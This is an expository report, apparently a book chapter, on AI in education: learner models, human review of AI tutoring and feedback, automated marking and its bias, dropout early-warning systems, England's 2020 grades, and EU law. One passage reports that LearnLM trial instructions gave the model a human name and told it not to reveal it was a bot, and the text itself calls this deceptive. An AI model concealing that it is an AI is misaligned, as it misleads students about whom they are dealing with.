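To choose problems sensibly, a student needs some idea of what she already knows. An open learner model shows her the system's estimate of her knowledge, often as a bar for each skill. In *Personalized Visualizations to Promote Young Learners' SRL*, Molenaar, Horvers and colleagues (2020) developed an app that shows young learners their progress in this way. Some open learner models also let students dispute or edit the estimate. Bodily, Kay and colleagues found that 81% of papers on open learner models described interactive systems, compared with 31% of papers on learning analytics dashboards.

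Suppose a student in the algebra class solves two equations and then mistypes the answer to a third. With the standard values used earlier, the estimate falls from 0.87 to 0.48, but the student knows that the error doesn't reflect her algebra skills. The table shows what she could do under three designs.

| Design | What the student can do | What happens after the typing error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
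| View only | Look at the estimate | She needs two more correct answers to pass 0.95 | She cannot correct a mistake in the record |
| Dispute | Ask the system to check the skill again | She solves one check problem, the system drops the error, and the estimate rises to 0.98 | A student without the skill has a 20% chance of guessing correctly |
| Edit | Set the estimate herself | She raises it above 0.95 and moves on | She may be wrong, or may want to skip the work |

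Letting students dispute the software's estimate seems the best compromise for most skills. Students can contribute information the software lacks, but they still have to provide evidence. A second check problem would reduce the chance of passing by guessing to 4%, but would take three more minutes. Disputing the estimate saves hardly any time after a single typing error, but it would save much more if a classmate had worked ten problems on the student's account.

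To dispute an estimate, a student has to know where it came from. Researchers call a model scrutable if she can examine the data behind it and how the system used that data. *Enhancing learning by Open Learner Model (OLM) driven data design* (Kay, Bartimote and colleagues, 2022) addresses the large and growing amount of data that digital tools already collect about learners. A bar that shows "48%" is open but barely scrutable. A note that the estimate fell because of her answer to the third equation would at least show the student which answer to question. Scrutability is harder to provide when the estimate comes from a neural network instead of four probabilities.

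### Deciding what to share

A student could also control the data that go into the estimate. But if she could withhold individual answers, the estimate would quickly become meaningless. A student who lacks a skill and guesses correctly one time in five would need about 15 attempts to collect three correct answers. If she shared only those three, the software would estimate her mastery at 0.98.

Letting students control who sees their data doesn't have this effect. The software could use all of a student's answers to choose her problems while hiding her errors from classmates or from next year's teacher. Hiding them from her current teacher would be riskier, because the teacher could no longer tell from the dashboard that she needed help. Low scorers gained the most from Lumilo, and some of them might have preferred to stay unnoticed.

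Students using a generative tutor also decide what to tell it about their work. Ma and colleagues describe the trade-off for programming courses. If the tutor automatically reads the assignment and the student's code, the student has less to do and the tutor misses fewer details. If the student describes the problem herself, she controls what she shares and has to work out what she doesn't understand, but she may leave out something important. The tutor could collect the assignment text automatically but ask before reading her drafts, which would protect the more personal material without making her retype the question.

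### Control that grows with competence

Many of these difficulties are worst for beginners, so it seems natural to give students more control as they improve. Corbalan and colleagues cite a recommendation to do this as long as the number of options stays manageable. *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency* recommends a similar progression within a single activity, from structured teacher guidance to more student autonomy.

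In the algebra class, a student might start by choosing among three suitable problems. Later she could choose which skill to practice, then when to stop, and eventually whether hints appear automatically. The early choices would let her practice deciding while a mistake wastes only a few minutes.

Someone has to judge when she is ready, which is difficult. The tutoring system already estimates her mastery of algebra, but knowing algebra is different from knowing how to study it. In the chess experiment, skilled players relied on the button too much, as beginners did. The button reduced learning less for highly motivated players, but they still learned less than similar players without it.

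Students can only partly judge themselves. Those in Pitts and colleagues' study had some idea of how much they had over-relied on the chatbot, but the chess players show that knowing about a bad habit may not be enough to stop it. Teachers can also overlook a quiet student who is ready for more freedom.

Tying control to test scores would also be unfair to students who start behind. They most need practice in choosing but would get fewer chances to do it, which is the self-directed learning paradox again. Long and Aleven's results give some reason to avoid this, since the lower-scoring half of their students did at least as well with a guided choice as with no choice.

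A better test would be to give every student a small choice from the start and have the software record how often she picks skills she has already mastered or asks for a hint before trying. The teacher could use this record to give her more or less control. Somebody would still have to decide how many poor choices are too many. Some choices that look poor also have good reasons, such as warming up with easy equations before a test, so the student should be able to see the record and explain it before the teacher takes a choice away.

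## Does human review improve what the AI does?

In Pitts and colleagues' experiment, the undergraduates who followed more of a chatbot's bad suggestions trusted it more afterwards, so schools can't rely on students alone to catch an AI's mistakes. One safeguard is human review, in which a teacher or tutor checks the AI's output before or after it takes effect. But reviewers miss some mistakes and introduce others, so review doesn't always improve the output.

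### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the algebra teacher has AI draft 400 short comments on students' work and reads each one before releasing it. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the teacher corrects, and *w* the share of correct drafts that the teacher spoils, for example by "correcting" a valid but unusual method. The comments that are wrong after review are the errors the teacher missed plus the ones the teacher introduced:

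final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review therefore lowers the error rate only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. The table uses invented numbers for a teacher who corrects half the errors (*c* = 0.5) and introduces an error into one correct draft in 20 (*w* = 0.05).

| AI's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors corrected | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
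| 20% | 80 of 400 | 40 | 16 | 56 (14%) |
| 5% | 20 of 400 | 10 | 19 | 29 (7.25%) |

The teacher is equally careful in both rows, but the better AI makes fewer errors for the teacher to fix and more accurate comments that the teacher might wrongly change. With these values, review does more harm than good once the AI's error rate falls below about 9%.

Real feedback can be that accurate. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in about 7% of 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote on statistics exams using the instructors' solutions. The errors ranged from small technical inaccuracies to misleading explanations. The teacher in the table would raise that rate to about 8.2%. If that teacher introduced errors into only one correct draft in 50, the rate would fall to 5.4%.

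The formula assumes that every comment is either right or wrong, that a corrected comment is right afterwards, and that *c* and *w* stay the same however good the AI is. It also counts all errors as equally bad, but a teacher who removes a false rule about negative numbers and makes two other comments a little vague has probably helped.

### Supervised tutoring: the LearnLM trial

In the British trial of LearnLM mentioned earlier, Google and Eedi, which runs a mathematics learning platform, tested supervised AI tutoring for seven weeks in May and June 2025. The 165 students were 13 to 15 years old and came from five secondary schools. When a student got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered help.

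The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get hints written in advance and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat session, the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor worked alone or supervised LearnLM. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both. When supervising, they had to revise each of LearnLM's drafts until they would have been happy to send it as their own.

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged. The figure is 76.4% if it includes drafts with only one or two characters changed, mostly to delete emojis. Tutors edited or rewrote the other drafts for pacing (44.3% of changes), clarity (33.6%) and tone (19.5%). Half of the changes affected 59 characters or fewer.

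*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports no harmful messages and only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. In one, LearnLM asked about three numbers when there were two. However, tutors looked for these errors only among the 926 drafts they had changed, so the count leaves out any errors they missed in drafts they approved unchanged. The trial therefore gives no value for *e* or *c*.

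The next table shows how students did after each kind of help. Each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, according to the researchers' statistical model.

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a second try at the same question | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Correct on any later question on the topic | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
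| Correct on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat written hints on the original topic. On the next topic, students tutored by supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those tutored by a human alone. The range for this difference is −1.4 to +12.4 points, so supervised LearnLM was probably better but may have been slightly worse.

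None of the students used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial compares tutors with and without AI drafts and cannot show what the tutors added to the AI. Students who received the unedited drafts might have learned just as much, given up when the questions went on too long, or learned more because no tutor let them stop early.

A trial that sent some drafts without review could answer this, but it would have to be large. The LearnLM trial had about 350 sessions in each group, enough to estimate the difference between groups on the next topic only to within about 7 points either way. Narrowing that to 2 points would take roughly 12 times as many sessions, or about 4,000 per group.

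Whether human review improves the AI's work matters because review makes up most of the cost of a supervised session. In a small simulation after the trial, tutors handled about 41 sessions an hour when supervising the AI, compared with 35 when tutoring on their own. Google and Eedi estimated that a supervised session cost 86 pence and a session with a tutor alone almost £1. The AI accounted for less than half a penny of the 86 pence, and the tutor's pay for the rest.

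Classroom teachers may review AI output less closely than the LearnLM tutors, whose job was to watch the conversation as it happened. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, analysed 1,349 AI drafts of feedback on short written answers, which 117 teachers could accept, edit or rewrite. The teachers accepted 77.8% unchanged, a rate similar to that of the LearnLM tutors, but they varied widely. About half never edited anything, while the most active tenth edited at least about two-thirds of their drafts.

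Teachers on this platform labelled each answer correct, partly correct or incorrect before the AI wrote its comment, so even those who accepted its draft had made the main decision themselves. But the AI could still explain a mistake badly, and a teacher who never edited anything would have accepted the bad explanation.

### Tutoring without review: StudentBench

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues at Handshake AI, 2026) tested AI tutors that no human supervised. The study included 2,383 adults preparing for questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Participants took a 27-question test in mathematics or verbal reasoning, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test. The AI tutors were general-purpose models with fairly simple instructions, and they planned the lesson and wrote the practice problems themselves.

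Participants with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and two extra correct answers. Their gains were 0.58 points smaller than those of participants with human tutors, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points smaller to 1.03 points larger. Northcutt and colleagues had counted any difference within about 4 points as equivalent, so the AI tutors met the standard for equivalence to human tutors. They also met it for mathematics alone, but the verbal reasoning results were too uncertain to establish equivalence.

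This is good evidence that adults can learn from an AI tutor for an hour without anybody checking its messages, but weaker evidence for leaving a class of 14-year-olds alone with one. The participants volunteered for a paid study and took the second test right after the tutoring. Only 140 sessions were with human tutors. No group practised alone, so part of the gain may have come from the practice problems.

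The analysis also left out 186 sessions in which participants hardly used the AI tutor, and kept 2,139 AI sessions. That makes sense in a test of how well AI teaches people who use it, but a school can't leave out students who hardly use it, and getting them to take part may be one of the main things a supervising adult does.

The AI tutors made mistakes too, though it isn't clear how many. Participants disputed about 11% of the answers that one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, gave to its own mathematics problems. Some of these objections were surely mistaken, and other participants probably accepted wrong answers.

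StudentBench tested only unsupervised AI tutors and the LearnLM trial tested only supervised ones, so neither study shows whether supervision improves tutoring. Comparing their results can't show this either, because the studies involved different learners, models and tests. StudentBench does show that AI tutoring can work without a person approving every message.

### When tutors get right and wrong advice

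To measure *c* and *w*, researchers need to know which of the AI's outputs are wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) met this requirement in *AI Knows Best?* for the tutor-training task of judging whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise is specific and mentions the student's effort, unlike "good job."

The participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people recruited online. Each judged five sets of 20 messages, one set without AI and four with a verdict from GPT-4. The researchers chose the messages so that GPT-4 judged 16 of every 20 correctly. The table compares the set without AI with the set that showed only GPT-4's verdict.

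| | Trained tutors | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without AI | 30.4% | 28.6% |
| Wrong with the AI's verdict | 29.7% | 25.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (1 − *c*) | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right (*w*) | 20.6% | 13.4% |

The AI alone was wrong 20% of the time. The formula gives an error rate for the tutors of 0.20 × 0.66 + 0.80 × 0.206, or about 30%, so their review increased errors by about half. Lay participants did somewhat better because they rejected fewer correct verdicts, although they also followed more of the wrong ones. With the tutors' values of *c* and *w*, review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than 38% of the time.

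The AI's bad advice caused only some of the mistakes in the third row. When tutors judged the same kind of messages without AI, they were wrong about 51.6% of those that the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI's verdict raised the error rate on such messages by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for lay participants. People and the AI evidently made mistakes on many of the same messages. A reviewer adds most when their mistakes differ from the AI's, as when a teacher has information about the student that the software lacks.

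When the AI gave written reasons for its verdicts, people followed both the correct and the wrong ones more often, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Tutors took about 10 seconds per message when they saw reasons, compared with 6 when they saw only a verdict.

The experiment may make the tutors look worse than they were. Two senior tutors and a researcher decided which answers counted as correct, and the two senior tutors had disagreed about some messages, so some of the rejected verdicts may have been matters of opinion. The trained tutors were also 18 to 29 years old, so the results may not apply to teachers with decades of experience.

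### Automation bias

People often rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as Chen and colleagues' participants did. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

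Reviewing the AI's drafts is a poor way to catch omissions. If a student makes two algebra mistakes and the AI's comment covers only one, the comment may look fine. The teacher would have to read the student's work to notice the other, which takes much of the time the AI was meant to save.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists reading breast scans were given wrong suggestions, supposedly from AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experience only partly protected them. People can also underuse good advice. In another experiment, doctors using GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

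Reviewers catch some kinds of error far more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Reviewers caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, and 79% of reviewers rejected it.

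A teacher checking AI feedback might notice a missing minus sign but overlook a plausible, mistaken explanation of why the student left it out. For a school, the second kind of error may matter more.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Reviewers who had to type in the right value caught fewer errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so they were no less accurate overall. A bonus for the best reviewers made no clear difference. Reviewers with more negative attitudes to AI were more accurate because they caught more errors, although they also rejected more correct figures.

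*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated analysis of experiments from many fields on people working with AI, found that people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Results varied widely between experiments.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises an earlier analysis of 106 experiments, in which combining people and AI tended to lower performance when making decisions but raise it when creating content. The combination also tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

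Feedback comments are content rather than decisions, so the findings on decisions may be too pessimistic for them. Borchers and colleagues cite a study of second-language writing that compared feedback from a teacher, from AI and from both. Students who got both improved most in coherence and grammatical accuracy. This suggests that teacher and AI feedback can complement each other, though adding a teacher's own feedback isn't quite the same as having the teacher check the AI's.

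### Why review weakens as AI improves

A reviewer who stays equally careful is less useful when the AI makes fewer errors, and reviewers probably become less careful. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed over-reliance on automation to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do will reasonably spend less time checking a system that is usually right. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) likewise lists people becoming less vigilant after repeated accurate outputs as one way collaboration with AI can go wrong.

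Suppose an AI gets 0.5% of comments wrong. A teacher who spends 30 seconds on each of 400 comments would read for 200 minutes and come across two errors. Few people could keep looking carefully for that long with so little to find, especially late in the evening.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment that supports this explanation. Recruiters given a better AI read applications less carefully and made worse decisions than those given a deliberately imperfect one. But Beck and colleagues found that reviewers checked seven AI figures equally well whether the first three they had seen were all right or all wrong. Three examples may be too few to change a habit, though, and a teacher might use the same software for a whole year.

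The errors that remain may also be harder to find. A new model might stop making arithmetic mistakes but still misjudge why a student made one. If reviewers catch 80% of the arithmetic mistakes and 30% of the misjudgments, *c* falls to 30% from somewhere between the two, even if they pay as much attention as before.

Reviewers can also lose the skills they need. In *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, Qadir and Mumtaz (2026) apply a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge to education. She argued that automation leaves people to monitor the machine, which they do poorly, and takes away the practice they need to stay able to step in. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians became worse at detecting tumours without AI within three months of starting to use it.

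A reviewer who approves everything neither fixes the AI's errors nor adds new ones, so the error rate stays the same. If the AI is very accurate, this may be better than having a reviewer who changes a lot. But the school is paying for a check that doesn't happen, and parents may believe that it does.

To keep review useful, a teacher could judge the student's answer before seeing the AI's draft. Deciding first reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but it takes longer, so it makes most sense for important work. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which test whether people follow AI too readily. A school could plant ten wrong drafts among 400 and count how many the teacher catches, which would give a rough value for *c*. It would have to remove any the teacher missed before students saw them.

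A teacher could also review only the draft comments most likely to be wrong. Suppose 20 of the 400 comments are wrong, and a program picks out 74 comments that include 14 of the errors. The teacher from the first table would correct seven errors and spoil three correct comments. That would leave 16 wrong comments after 37 minutes of reading, compared with 29 after 200 minutes if the teacher reviewed all 400.

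It isn't certain that programs can choose well which drafts teachers should review. Borchers and colleagues trained one to predict which drafts teachers would edit. Given one draft that a teacher had edited and one that no teacher had, it ranked the edited one higher about 75% of the time. But teachers edit drafts for many reasons and leave some errors uncorrected. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) tested AI reviewers that rate feedback for quality and false statements before students see it. It recommends them for screening feedback, but not as a substitute for teachers' knowledge of the context. An AI reviewer might also make the same mistakes as the AI it checks.

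### What review does besides catching errors

Only five of the 926 changes in the LearnLM trial corrected what the tutors counted as a factual error, so the formula would miss nearly all of their changes.

The tutors most often changed the pace. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer, and all five tutors the researchers interviewed said this could frustrate students. In one case, LearnLM asked a student to explain why their answer was right, but the tutor explained the step instead. This probably kept the student from losing patience, but it also meant the student didn't have to explain the reasoning. Without data on what students learned from each version, it is hard to tell whether such changes helped.

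Brazilian teachers on the platform that Borchers and colleagues studied also shortened many of the drafts they edited, from 48 words to 41 on average. They often replaced fuller explanations with brief corrections. A student may be more likely to read a shorter comment, but it can leave out the explanation that would help them avoid the same mistake next time.

Tutors can also make a message more personal. One liked to greet students she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions. Others removed emojis because they seemed fake. Software could keep such records and use fewer emojis, so these edits may become unnecessary. But a student may still care that a person has read their work. Borchers and colleagues cite a study in which students who knew that feedback came from AI found it less credible than equivalent human feedback.

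The LearnLM trial also raised a question of honesty, because its instructions gave the model a human name and told it not to reveal that it was a bot. Students had learned beforehand that tutors might use AI. A tutor approved each message, so students were indirectly dealing with a person, but without the tutor the same instructions would have been plainly deceptive.

Review can also make someone accountable, which matters most for decisions such as grades. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires that what the system did be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A teacher who approves 400 comments in ten minutes has only formal control over them and would not meet this requirement.

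Finally, reviewers can learn from what they read. Three of the five tutors said that supervising LearnLM had improved their own teaching. One had started asking students why they chose an answer instead of trying to identify the misunderstanding herself. If tutors used such ideas when working alone, the trial may have understated how much LearnLM's drafts helped.

This seems to conflict with the study of clinicians, whose skills declined. One possible reason for the difference is that the LearnLM tutors also kept teaching without AI, often on the same day. A school could similarly have teachers write some of the comments themselves, which would keep them in practice and give the school a standard for judging the AI's drafts.

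## What must a human decide when AI grades, flags or selects students?

A student can lose a university place because of a wrong exam grade before anyone notices the mistake, whereas a teacher who misses an error in a feedback comment can correct it the next day. Grades, risk flags and admission decisions also reach people who have never met the student and can't tell how much of the judgement came from software.

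### Four ways to divide the marking

Schools and exam boards can combine automated scoring with human marking in several ways. The table shows how four of them would work for 400 essays, if a person takes ten minutes to mark each one. The human times are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Who marks | Human time | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | The AI marks all 400 | None | Any that no student disputes |
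| AI with human sampling | The AI marks all 400, and a person re-marks 40 | 7 hours | Those outside the sample, unless the sample reveals a pattern |
| Person with AI draft | The AI proposes each mark, and a person spends four minutes checking it | 27 hours | Those that look plausible to someone who has seen the AI's mark |
| AI as second marker | A person and the AI each mark all 400, and a person re-marks any essay where they differ widely | 67 hours, plus re-marking | Those that the person and the AI both make |

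Using AI as a second marker saves no human time, but it may catch mistakes by a tired examiner. Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac tried this with 70 handwritten exams and two OpenAI models in *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025). The AI's marks agreed more closely with the instructors' when the models had template answers to compare with. The researchers suggest re-marking exams where the difference between the human and AI marks falls outside limits expected to contain 95% of the differences. That rule would flag three or four of the 70 exams however well the instructors had marked. A fixed limit, such as ten points, would flag more exams in a year when the marking went badly.

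Sampling works best if the software can identify the answers it has probably marked wrongly. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI marks matched the benchmark marks on more than 91% of responses, and people were referred the ones the software was less confident about. The association, which promotes technology in assessment, doesn't name the project or say what the questions were, which matters because 91% agreement is much easier to reach on one-word answers than on essays.

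### How closely AI agrees with human markers

When general-purpose models mark essays, their confidence ratings don't seem to show which marks are wrong. For *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities in March 2026. They found the models' ratings of their own confidence uninformative. For each model, they tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments and tested the best one on the rest. The table gives the range across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. A correlation of 1 would mean the AI ranked the assignments exactly as the human markers did, and 0 would mean no relation between the rankings.

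| | Cambridge | Manchester Metropolitan | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human marks | 0.58–0.67 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.43–0.46 |
| Average error (points out of 100) | 5.0–6.3 | 8.3–8.6 | 5.1–5.9 |
| Same degree class as the human mark | 55–62% | 34–37% | 48–57% |

Human markers disagree too. Corsi and colleagues cite a study of compulsory courses in a British psychology degree, where the correlation between two people's marks for the same work ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, depending on the course. By that standard, the AI did about as well at Cambridge as a human second marker, but fell slightly below the human range at the other two universities. In school exams, disagreement depends on the subject. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, estimated in *Marking consistency metrics* (2018) that the probability of students getting the grade senior examiners would have given was about 0.96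 in mathematics but only 0.52 in English language and literature.

Some of the AI's apparent errors may therefore be human errors. Each assignment in the three-university study had a single agreed mark, so the researchers couldn't tell the AI's errors from the human markers' errors.

The AI also gave too many middling marks. On average, it marked assignments that humans scored below 50 about 12 points higher than the humans did, and first-class assignments (70 or above) about 12 points lower. Any second marker would show some of this pattern, because an extreme mark is often partly luck. But the AI's marks were also less spread out, with a standard deviation between 46% and 83% of that of the human marks.

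This makes sampling harder. The AI might give 57 to an essay that a person would mark at 45, so a department that re-marked only the essays with low AI marks would miss it. A random sample would at least reveal that the AI marks such essays higher than a person would.

Asking a second AI wouldn't help much, because all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Neither telling the models to avoid bunching their marks nor giving them the full marking criteria improved any of them. Each model was consistent with itself, though. When it marked the same work five times, the degree class stayed the same for at least 87% of assignments.

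The models had no marked examples to learn from. Newer models, or models given such examples, might do better. Corsi and colleagues recommend that universities test AI marking on their own assignments and repeat the test whenever the model changes. A university that follows this advice will always need people to mark some of the work.

### Bias and students' reactions

The three models also gave higher marks to work with more complex sentences, a feature that had no detectable effect on the human marks. As a result, students who write in a second language could lose marks in a subject that isn't about language.

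Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, looked for bias in the automatic scoring of short science answers by eighth-graders in California. They trained an older language model, BERT, on answers that people had scored, varying the proportion of answers from students still learning English. They found no significant bias when about 1,000 or more English learners had answered a question. The gap between the average scores BERT gave English learners and other students also stayed close to the gap in the human scores.

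With only about 200 English learners, the choice of training answers affected the gap between their scores and other students'. On questions worth up to two points, the typical gap was 0.49 points in the human scores, 0.37 when the model was trained on equal numbers from both groups, and 0.14 when it was trained only on English learners. A smaller gap is fairer only if the human scorers had been too hard on English learners.

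The accuracy figures could also hide lower accuracy for English learners, who made up only about 15% of students. A model that scored 95% of other students' answers correctly and 82% of English learners' would still be 93% accurate overall. Comparing average scores would reveal this gap only if the wrong scores were mostly too high or mostly too low.

Students may accept AI marks more readily for practice than for exams. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, had GPT-4 mark 155 programming students' explanations of short pieces of code. A random half read how the researchers had tested the grader and how accurate it was. On a scale from −2 to 2, these students rated its accuracy 0.90 on average, compared with 0.59 for the others, but they were no more willing to have it grade a test. Both groups were fairly open to having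 it grade a test, but more open to using it for exam preparation. The exercise earned only a little extra credit, so the students had little to lose from a wrong mark.

Teachers were more doubtful in a trial that Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*. The 19 teachers, from Washington state, often found the AI's written comments useful as a first draft but distrusted its scores. In one class, the AI scored some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on the same ten-point assessment. When an English teacher's students asked why very positive comments had come with a low score, the teacher had to explain a mark the AI had given.

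### Early-warning systems

With an early-warning system like Montana's, somebody has to choose the cutoff for flagging students at risk of dropping out, and school staff have to decide what to do about each flagged student. Suppose 100 of a district's 1,000 students will drop out unless they get help, and counsellors spend half an hour with every student the system flags. The table shows invented results for Montana's two cutoffs.

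| Cutoff | Students flagged | Flagged students who would drop out | Future dropouts missed | Counsellors' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 250 | 80 (32%) | 20 | 125 hours |
| 0.35 | 80 | 45 (56%) | 55 | 40 hours |

The lower cutoff is better if the counsellors have 125 hours. If they have only 40 hours, they might reach 80 of the 250 students more or less at random and find about 26 of the future dropouts, compared with 45 at the higher cutoff. The right cutoff depends on how much help the school can give, and people at the school know that better than the formula's designers do.

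Identifying the students most at risk of dropping out may do little to help them graduate. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System scored students years before they were due to graduate and left schools to decide how to respond. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of the system's data and found that it ranked students accurately by risk. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

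*False Alarm* (2023), an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, reported that nearly three-quarters of the system's predictions that a student would not graduate on time were wrong. False alarms were also more common for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. The system could still be ranking students accurately by risk. If 10% of all students fail to graduate on time, a flagged group in which 25% fail to do so has two and a half times the average risk, even though most of its members will graduate on time. A flag is therefore a reason to talk to a student, but a poor basis for predicting whether she will graduate on time.

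The weak results could come from what schools did with the flags, since even an accurate prediction doesn't help a student if the counsellor has no support to offer. A randomised trial in 73 high schools in the Midwest suggests that an organised response matters (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017). In the programme it tested, school teams regularly reviewed warning signs, assigned students to support and checked whether it worked. After a year, 10% of students in schools with the programme were chronically absent, compared with 14% in the other schools, and 21% had failed a course, compared with 26%. The trial was too short to measure graduation.

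Perdomo and colleagues offer another explanation. Dropouts were so concentrated in certain schools and districts that the state could have directed help just as efficiently without individual scores. Counsellors would then not need to label any students, and the main decision would be how much money to send to which schools.

The prediction therefore seems to have been the smaller problem in Wisconsin, except for the unequal false alarms. Those would do the most harm if schools used the scores to withhold something. An unnecessary conversation with a counsellor takes half an hour of a student's time, but if her school used the same flag to keep her out of advanced algebra, it could limit which courses she takes for years.

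### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England cancelled its summer exams. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual expected many of the grades to be too generous, so it used a statistical model to keep results in line with earlier years.

For larger groups, the model did not use the teachers' grades. It used the school's results in previous years, adjusted for the current students' earlier exam results, to predict how many students would get each grade. It then assigned those grades in the order the teachers had ranked the students.

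Suppose a teacher proposed five As, eight Bs, six Cs and a D for 20 students, and the model allowed two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The student ranked third would drop from an A to a B, and 11 of the 20 would lose a grade. Better work would have helped them only if it had moved them up the ranking at a classmate's expense.

The model lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed for A-levels, the exams that most English students need for university, and raised about 2%. Students got these results on 13 August. After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual replaced the model's results by giving each student the higher of the two grades, the teacher's or the model's. The share of A and A* grades was about 25% in 2019, about 28% under the model and about 38% after the change.

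The 2020 model kept national results close to those of earlier years, but it did not give students the consistency that had seemed a strong reason to prefer a fixed rule for the student with 59% in the algebra class. Two students who had done equally good work could get different grades because their schools had different histories. The model also relied on teachers' grades for groups of roughly five or fewer students and gave those grades some weight for groups of up to about 15. This favoured private schools, which tend to have smaller classes. The share of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

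Returning to teachers' grades didn't make the results consistent either. Students whose teachers graded strictly lost out to those whose teachers graded generously, and the sharp rise in top grades made it harder to compare students with those from other years. A fixed rule that adds up each student's own marks would avoid both problems, but in 2020 there were no exam marks to add up. Consistency is therefore a reason to automate only if the rule uses comparable evidence about each student.

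The case is a warning about automated decisions in general rather than AI specifically, though that distinction probably made no difference to a student who had lost a university place. The model followed a fixed procedure, whereas Ofqual (2024) reserves the term AI for systems that can adapt beyond their original purpose and make decisions without a person.

### What the law requires in December 2026

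The EU's AI Act classes four uses of AI in education as high-risk: deciding who gets into an institution, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education someone should get, and detecting cheating in tests. The list doesn't name early-warning systems, but one that steered students into a lower track would probably be covered. It couldn't use the exemption for minor or preparatory tasks, because software that profiles individuals doesn't qualify.

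The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, avoid over-relying on them, and disregard or reverse their output. Schools and universities must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every mark.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline from October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late, and only one had come out by October. The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. They include a ban on software that infers students' emotions, except for medical or safety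 reasons.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already covers some of the same decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Guidance from European data protection authorities gives university admission as an example. The article allows such decisions with explicit consent, where a contract makes them necessary, or under a specific law. In the first two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

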